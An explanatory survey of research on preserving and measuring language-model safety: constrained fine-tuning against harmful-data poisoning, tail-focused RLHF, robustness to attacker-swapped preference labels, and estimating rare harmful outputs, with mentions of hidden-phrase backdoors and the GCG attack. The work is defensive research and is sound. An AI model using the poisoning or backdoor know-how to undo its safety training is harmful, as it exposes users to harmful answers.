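A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for a new task may want to keep it safe without making it safer. One common defence limits the average increase in loss on a set of safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit the share of safety examples that get noticeably worse. They define the degradation of example *i* as

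$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is a safe answer to prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, and θ<sub>0</sub> are the parameters before fine-tuning. A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less probable.

Their proof constructs a case in which a limit on average degradation is not enough. Suppose the average may not exceed μ, and a degradation above some larger number τ is unacceptable. Let a share α of the examples degrade by slightly more than τ and the rest not at all. The average is then slightly more than ατ, which can satisfy the limit whenever ατ is below μ. If μ is 0.1 and τ is 1, for example, 9% of the examples could degrade by 1.1 each, for an average of 0.099.

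No example improves in this construction, so the average limits the share of examples that can exceed the threshold to μ/τ, or 10% here. But in practice, some safety examples improve during fine-tuning and offset the damage to others. If half improve by 2 and half degrade by 2, the average change is zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a chance constraint, which limits the share of examples beyond the threshold:

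$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator **1** is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. It has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to the other, so they replace it with a ramp:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

The ramp is never below the indicator, so any model that satisfies the second constraint also satisfies the first. β sets the slope of the ramp.

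In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, α is 5% and β is 10. With these values, the ramp is 10 × max(Δ<sub>i</sub>, 0), and the constraint limits the average degradation to 0.005, counting every improvement as zero so that improvements cannot offset damage. It also keeps the average degradation of the worst 5% of examples to 0.1 or less. However, it gives all degraded examples the same weight, so the correction does not concentrate on the worst of them.

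To enforce the constraint, they adjust each training step. The ordinary step follows −∇*L*, where *L* is the loss on the new task. They look for the closest direction *d* that satisfies ∇*g* · *d* ≤ −κ*g*, which is

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\Big)$$

They set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so that the predicted value of *g* after the step is at most zero. If the ordinary step meets this condition, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Suppose instead that *g* is zero, the ordinary step is (1, 1) and ∇*g* is (1, 0). The corrected step is then (0, 1), which keeps the part of the update that does not worsen results on the safety examples.

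The guarantee requires exact values of *g* and its gradient, but each step estimates them from ten random safety examples. In 60% of steps, the batch contains none of the worst 5% of examples. The method also roughly doubles the time per step.

### Results at the average and in the tail

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on two Qwen-3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers to harmful prompts. The ordinary tasks were SST-2 (film-review sentiment), AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K. Each model then answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. Answers with an estimate above 0.4 counted as flagged.

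The first stage, the safety fine-tuning, produced one of the few direct measurements of an average and a tail moving in opposite directions in a language model. For the 4B Qwen model, the share of flagged prompts fell, but the upper percentiles of the classifier's estimate rose:

| Qwen-3.5-4B | Flagged prompts | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
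| Before safety fine-tuning | 43.0% | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.938 |
| After safety fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 |

These figures come from one checkpoint and have no error bars, so chance might explain the rise of 0.031 at the 90th percentile. They also measure how confident the classifier was about each answer, not how severe the harm would be or how often the model would give that answer again. For the other two models, the safety fine-tuning made even the average worse. The share of flagged prompts rose from 43.4% to 54.6% for the 9B Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama.

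After the poisoned fine-tuning, the chance-constrained method usually kept the share of flagged prompts close to where the safety stage had left it. For the 4B model on the sentiment task, it was 34.0%, compared with 54.6% without a defence. But the method did not consistently have the best tail. These are the results for the 9B model, alongside SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights after fine-tuning, and AsFT, which penalises updates that leave a direction associated with safety:

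| Qwen-3.5-9B | Flagged, SST-2 | 90th percentile, SST-2 | 90th percentile, AG News | 90th percentile, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoned fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 25.0% |
| No defence | 67.0% | 0.898 | 0.885 | 0.947 | 30.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 53.1% | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.760 | 25.8% |
| AsFT | 52.9% | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.801 | 23.5% |
| Chance constraint | 53.9% | 0.836 | 0.822 | 0.857 | 32.5% |

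SafeLoRA and AsFT both beat the new method on 90th-percentile harmfulness in all three tasks, although the paper's abstract says the new method "consistently outperforms" existing defences. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. On the sentiment task, the share of flagged prompts fell slightly from its starting level under the new method, but 90th-percentile harmfulness rose from 0.781 to 0.836. This may be because the constraint protects the probability of particular safe answers in the training set, whereas the test measures how harmful the model's responses to new prompts are.

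The method's advantage is that the model can still learn the new task. On mathematics, the 9B model scored higher with it than with SafeLoRA or AsFT. The 4B model scored 26.7%, about twice its score with either of those methods, but far below the 63.3% it reached without a defence.

### Training on the worst answers in each batch

CVaR can also replace the average in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the language model's answers. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) update the model using only the lowest-scoring answers in each batch.

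Training on only the worst answers from the start could leave the model with too few good answers to learn from. Training therefore begins with a model fine-tuned on positive or harmless text and uses whole batches at first. The share of answers used then falls at a steady rate to α. If α is 20%, the model ends up learning from the worst fifth of each batch.

The experiments tested GPT-2 on completing film reviews in a positive tone and on continuing toxic text harmlessly. On film-review prompts from the negative end of the range, the average sentiment score of the completions was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse version. Scores for avoiding toxicity on the worst prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. The risk-averse model also had better average scores over all prompts. But its perplexity on positive reviews rose from 44.3 to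 47.4, a sign that it had become slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The tail in these results consists of difficult prompts, and the scores are averages over the completions, so they do not show how bad the worst completion of an ordinary prompt would be. Liu and colleagues, who also train with CVaR, measured this more directly by averaging the lowest-scoring answers. They used the risk-averse method to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at different values of α. In this table, higher scores are better, and the average over the worst 80% of answers is a rough substitute for the full average.

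| Trained on the worst | Safety score, worst 20% | Safety score, worst 80% | Film-review score, worst 20% | Film-review score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% gave the best results in both columns. On film reviews, it improved the tail but lowered the near-average score by 0.10, which is smaller than the error bars of about 0.25. If training always found the best model for its objective, training on nearly all the answers should give close to the best near-average score. It did not on the safety task, so part of the gain there probably came from more effective training and might not appear with a larger model or a longer run.

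### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Choosing α is partly arbitrary, and a model can improve on its worst 5% of answers while getting worse on its worst 1%. First-order stochastic dominance rules this out. It requires the new model to be no more likely than the old one to exceed any level of harm. If *Q*(*u*) is the harm score at quantile *u*, the requirement is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(u) \le Q_{\text{old}}(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

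A model that satisfies it has an average and a CVaR no higher than before, whatever the value of α.

Because this is hard to enforce directly, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use a substitute:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{old}}(u)-Q_{\text{new}}(u),\,0\big)\,du \;\ge\; \delta$$

The weights *w*(*u*) set how much each quantile counts. Equal weights give the average, and weights only on the highest quantiles give CVaR. The number δ is the required total improvement.

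The substitute adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that got worse. Suppose the weights are equal and δ is 10, the value Chittepu and colleagues used. If harm scores fall by 11 at every quantile up to the 95th, the total is 10.45 and the constraint holds, even if the worst 5% of answers have become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average or CVaR, depending on the weights, improves by at least δ minus the weighted total of the increases in harm. This guarantees an improvement only if the weighted total of the increases is below δ. They report that this total typically approaches zero as training converges.

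On Qwen2.5-3B, the new method with CVaR weights reduced harm in the tail further than Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score. A scoring model rated 97% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. However, the new method's average harm score was higher, by somewhat less than a tenth of the improvement Safe RLHF had made over the starting model. Its answers also received the higher helpfulness score less often.

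On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used to train either model, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time, more harmful 24.9% of the time, and tied otherwise. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The version that concentrated the weight around a single quantile did worst, with a safe share of only 88% and a much worse average harm score than Safe RLHF's.

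### Looking for bad answers on purpose

All these reinforcement-learning methods depend on the model producing bad answers during training. If an answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a batch of 64 answers to the same prompt will contain it only 6% of the time. As the model improves, its bad answers become rarer and training corrects them less often.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find these answers. It aims to sample answers *y* to prompt *x* from the distribution

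$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *r* is the reward and β controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. Suppose β is 1 and a model gives a bad answer with a reward of −5 once in a thousand times, and otherwise a good answer with a reward of 5. Under the new distribution, the bad answer has a probability of about 96%. Their method, RePULSe, combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own answers with a second term that lowers the probability of the bad answers the search has found.

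In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe generally offered a better trade-off than the alternatives between the probability of very bad answers and average reward, after a penalty for moving far from the original model. It also appeared to lower the success rate of the automated attack GCG, although that test used only ten prompts. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was very bad, a stricter test than most in this field.

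RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update as ordinary methods, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates to keep the total equal. This worked when training was close to finished. With a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better. RePULSe also trains a model to produce harmful answers, and that model could be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

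### How corrupted examples take over the tail

CVaR can give an example a weight as high as 1/α. At α = 5%, an example in the tail has 20 times the influence it would have in an ordinary average.

Suppose 2% of the training data is corrupted and all of it falls in the worst 5% by loss. The corrupted data then makes up 40% of what CVaR optimizes. If another 1% of the data consists of rare valid examples that also fall in the worst 5%, those make up 20% of what CVaR optimizes. The rare examples have gained influence, but the corrupted ones still have twice as much and may teach the model the opposite behaviour. Maximum-loss training is even more fragile, since a single example with an impossible label can determine the result.

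Group methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a tenth of the answers in one group are wrong, the model may never reach a low loss on that group unless it learns the errors. Training then keeps giving the group extra weight, which leaves less for groups that could still improve.

For maximum-loss training, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler assume that the data contains fewer outliers, by which they mean bad examples, than rare examples. One of their remedies lets training ignore up to *K* examples and minimise the highest loss among the others:

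$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\; \max_i\; (1-\xi_i)\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \xi_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_i \xi_i \le K$$

Setting ξ<sub>i</sub> to 1 removes example *i*. If there are 20 outliers and 50 rare examples, setting *K* to 20 leaves at least 30 rare examples in the objective. If there are 50 outliers and 20 rare examples, *K* would have to be 50 to remove all the outliers, and the method could then remove every rare example instead.

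Their other remedy is to train on a small random sample that probably contains no outliers but still has enough rare examples. In the case they work through, the chance of failure is at most 3% if there are about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier. This ratio is probably higher than necessary, but few safety datasets could reach it for a rare language or type of attack.

### Trimming first, then weighting the tail

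DORO, a method from 2021 whose name stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization, combines trimming with CVaR. It drops the small share of examples with the highest losses and then concentrates on the worst of those that remain. If ℓ<sub>(1)</sub> is the highest of *n* losses, ℓ<sub>(2)</sub> the next, and so on, the CVaR version minimises

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(n-k)}\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+\alpha(n-k)} \ell_{(i)}$$

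where *k* is the number of examples dropped. In practice, the method repeats the selection in each batch, as loss truncation does, but gives extra weight to the examples just below the cut-off.

Whether this helps depends on which examples have the highest losses. A dataset of 10,000 examples might include 200 that are corrupted and 100 that are rare but valid, all with higher losses than the rest. The table shows each kind's share of the objective if DORO drops the 2% of examples with the highest losses and then applies CVaR to the worst 5% of the remainder.

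| Objective | Corrupted | Rare valid | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| DORO, corrupted examples have the highest losses | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| DORO, rare examples have the highest losses | 20% | 0% | 80% |

In the third row, trimming solves the problem. In the fourth, trimming removes every rare example and half of the corrupted ones, and CVaR then gives extra weight to the remaining corrupted examples. The SVHN experiment resembles the third row, because its mislabelled images were mostly at the extreme of the ranking, with rare valid images just above them. A set of refusals with predictable labelling errors might resemble the fourth.

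Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, limit the influence of suspect data without trimming it. In their setting, a learner takes part in *K* rounds, receives one preference label in each, and tries to maximise CVaR while an attacker may swap up to *C* labels. They measure regret, which is the learner's total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best possible policy. When the learner knows how its actions affect outcomes, the main terms in their upper bound on regret are proportional to

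$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning from a limited number of honest labels, and the second is the cost of the attack. Moving from the average (α = 1) to the worst 5% multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20. Focusing on the tail therefore makes corrupted labels a relatively larger part of the problem.

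Their method gives each comparison an uncertainty score *u*, which is high when earlier comparisons provide little information about that kind of comparison. It then weights the comparison by min(1, χ/*u*), where χ is a fixed limit. If χ is 0.1 and *u* is 0.5, the weight is 0.2. The method sets the weight before it receives the label, so a swapped label cannot affect its own weight.

In a small simulation with nine possible actions and four outcomes, attackers swapped 20 of 6,000 labels and the learner optimized the worst 20% of results. With known transitions, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a similar method that gave every comparison full weight. A learner that ignored the possibility of an attack could sometimes do better. But when an attacker swapped 80 labels, that learner's estimated range for the true reward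 no longer contained the right value in all ten runs.

The test involved no language model. The method also gives less weight to correct comparisons of an unfamiliar kind, because their uncertainty scores are high too. Later comparisons of that kind get more weight as similar ones accumulate, but a kind that appears only once never gets full weight.

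## Estimating how often a model fails on rare inputs

After any of these training methods, a developer still needs to know how often the finished model fails in rare cases. Sampling answers at random is the simplest way to find out, but finding a one-in-a-million failure with 95% confidence takes about three million samples. Methods that need fewer samples either make failures more common during the test and correct the estimate afterwards, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

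### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful prompts with no jailbreak added. They first generated one answer per prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, one most-probable answer each | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
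|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is an increase from five prompts to about 232. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer prompts, but after 1,000 samples per prompt it had given harmful answers to more.

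This can happen because the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in *k* samples is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> across prompts, where *p* is a prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose Model C gives a harmful answer half the time on 3% of prompts and never on the rest. Model D gives one half the time on 0.5% of prompts, one time in a thousand on another 50%, and never on the rest.

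| Samples per prompt | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 50.5% |

Model D is safer for users who ask once, and it produces fewer harmful answers in total however many people ask. But Model C is safer against someone who can ask the same question a hundred times and needs only one harmful answer, so a developer has to decide how many attempts to plan for before ranking the models.

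Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate for rare failures. Ten harmful answers give an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If there are no harmful answers, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. The test also needed more than three million answers from each model.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With *k* answers *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>k</sub>* from the second model, the estimated elicitation probability of prompt *x* is

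$$\hat P(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability of an answer under the original model, *q* is its probability under the second model, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because an answer that the second model gives a thousand times as often as the original does counts for a thousandth as much.

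Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the second model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 draws from the second model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. 500 answers drawn from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

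In this ideal case, direct sampling would need about five million answers to be as precise. In practice the method saves fewer samples, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways and the weights vary between them. Angell and colleagues matched their direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two faults that don't involve harmful requests, and it saved most when the fault was rare.

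They make the second model by changing the original's internal activations so that it refuses less often but otherwise stays similar. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model.

The second model also has to produce every kind of failure that matters often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model gives another harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001, but the second model gives it with a probability of only 0.00001. The answer would appear in about 0.5% of runs of 500 draws, with a weight of 10. Almost every run would give an estimate of 0.0001 instead of the true 0.0002, and the few runs that included the second answer would give about 0.02. The average over many runs is correct, but a developer who does one run will probably get half the true value.

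Angell and colleagues used estimates that need less compute to test how much a prompt's wording matters. They had another language model reword 309 of the prompts in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for one prompt therefore can't be assumed to apply to other wordings of the same question.

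They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts. A new kind of request could behave differently.

### Searching for rare inputs

The same techniques can estimate how often a model fails across many inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a form of extrapolation on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often each model's top choice for the next token would be a given token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities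 between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

One importance-sampling method changes the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The main extrapolation method needs no examples of the rare output. It records the model's internal state just before the model chooses a token, and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which turns about 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial states that would produce the target token.

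They scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. This loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where they are more dangerous than overestimates. The table gives average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
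| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost never find such rare outputs in 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best at every size, and the random walk gained an advantage as the models grew. But Wu and Hilton first rescaled all the methods' estimates to fit the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

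Recombining states assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which is often false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that this mostly leads to overestimates for rare events. Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A backdoor triggered only by a long secret phrase would be just as hard to find by searching.

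*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to full-sized language models by learning which kinds of question they tend to get wrong and asking those more often. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, estimated failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. A random test of 1,000 questions would be unlikely to show such a difference, because each model would make at most one error on average.

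For closed models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts produce extremely long answers. The tester tries 100 prompts, keeps the ten with the longest answers, and makes variants of those until there are 100 prompts with answers at least as long as the shortest of the ten. If the tester does this three times and 30 of the final 100 answers are long enough to count, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. This takes about 370 answers. Sampling that many directly would find at least one case only about 10% of the time.

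Eshra and colleagues tested the method on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers. The method works well for length because each answer's length measures how close the model came to the threshold. If a judge labelled answers only as harmful or harmless, the search would have no such measure to guide it. Their prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, so they caution that the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

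### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test at all. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores

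$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the test's ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, they find the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose we test 1,000 prompts and fit a line to the results, and on that line one prompt in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the highest expected score by 0.5.

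| Number of prompts | Highest expected score | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a failure even if the developer sampled each one a thousand times. Yet a million prompts are forecast to include one that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts.

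Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. They compared the method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

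Fitting only the highest scores gave an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer with only one test set can't tell whether their forecast is one of the fairly good ones or one of the very bad ones.

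The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of *n* prompts once. This chance could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. From 1,000 test prompts, the average forecasting error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error in forecasting the riskiest prompt's probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, partly because many of these probabilities were already high.

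In all these tests, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break this assumption.

### When the test misses a kind of input

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes in all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At the worst size for each model, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

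These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and the offensive word is a crude measure of harm. In other tests on user prompts, the forecasts were often too high rather than too low. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores. One of those four was a similar offensive-word score, for which the average forecast had been too low with 1,000 prompts.

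Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors partly to chance in which prompts are in the test. With ten scores, this tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the 34% rate of underestimates in Jones and colleagues' results. The true relationship may also curve, which can push the forecast either way. For example, if scores level off near a ceiling, a straight line will continue past it.

The third cause is a kind of input too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Layouts with many traps make up 0.15% of the total. A test of 96 layouts contains none 87% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 contains at least one 94% of the time. When the test contains none, the line describes only the common layouts, and the forecast can be far too low.

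A better formula can't fix this, because scores on common inputs may carry no information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

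On new inputs, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 in the grid and about 60 in a game where a small language model must keep a password secret. The error itself therefore shrank by factors of about four and eight. In the password game, this training reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against leaks did, and it improved the forecast much more. In the grid, ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecast just as much as this training did.

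The method can also make a model more predictable by making it fail more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and never reshuffled the split, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main version therefore blocks changes that would raise a risk score. On the toxic prompts, their first training runs made the models answer almost entirely in asterisks. A gentler version kept the answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of input that nobody has collected.

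### Forecasts after rare examples have gone

A missing kind of input matters most when an earlier training step has discarded or down-weighted examples of it. Safety training on the remaining data lowers the risk on common prompts, and so lowers the forecast, but the risk on the rare prompts may stay the same or rise. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that even training on all the data can lower common risks more than rare ones, which widens the gap between them while average risk falls.

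To see how large the effect could be, we can take the line from the worked example and add a rare kind of prompt, one in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. Suppose safety training lowers every common prompt's score by 0.5, but the filter has removed the rare examples, so the failure rate on the rare prompts rises from 10% to 30%.

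| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| Actual failure rate on the rare prompts | 10% | 30% |
| Actual rate divided by forecast | 9 | 485 |

The forecast now looks 18 times better even though the worst case is three times worse. None of these studies measured forecasts before and after filtering, so the size of the effect in real safety training is unknown.

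Adding more random prompts to the test would improve the forecast only slowly. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one of the rare kind, and more to include enough of them to affect a line fitted to ten scores. If the developer has already thought of that kind of prompt, collecting examples deliberately and forecasting their risk separately would take less work.

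Real traffic can include kinds of input that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using realistic conversations to preview how a new model will behave. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this method estimated failure rates better than tests on deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. However, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It also can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in the sampled conversations.

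A developer can combine the two approaches by sampling risky parts of real traffic more heavily and weighting the results. Suppose 1,000 of a million logged conversations are in a rare language, and the developer tests 500 of those and 500 others. Each tested conversation in the rare language then stands for two, and each of the others for 1,998. If the model fails on 50 of the rare-language conversations, they count as 100 failures in the million.

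*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, which estimates every day how often users see posts that break the site's rules. The system is more likely to pick posts that many people saw or that another model rates as risky. It also gives every post some chance of selection, because otherwise the estimate would leave out any violation that the risk model had missed.

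### Errors by automated judges

These methods need someone to decide which answers are failures, and with thousands of answers this is usually another language model. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge catches a share *r* of failures, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and about half of the flagged answers are fine. Dobi and colleagues point out that false alarms therefore matter more than misses when failures are rare. Missing a tenth of the failures lowers the estimate by a tenth, but false alarms can raise it to many times the true rate.

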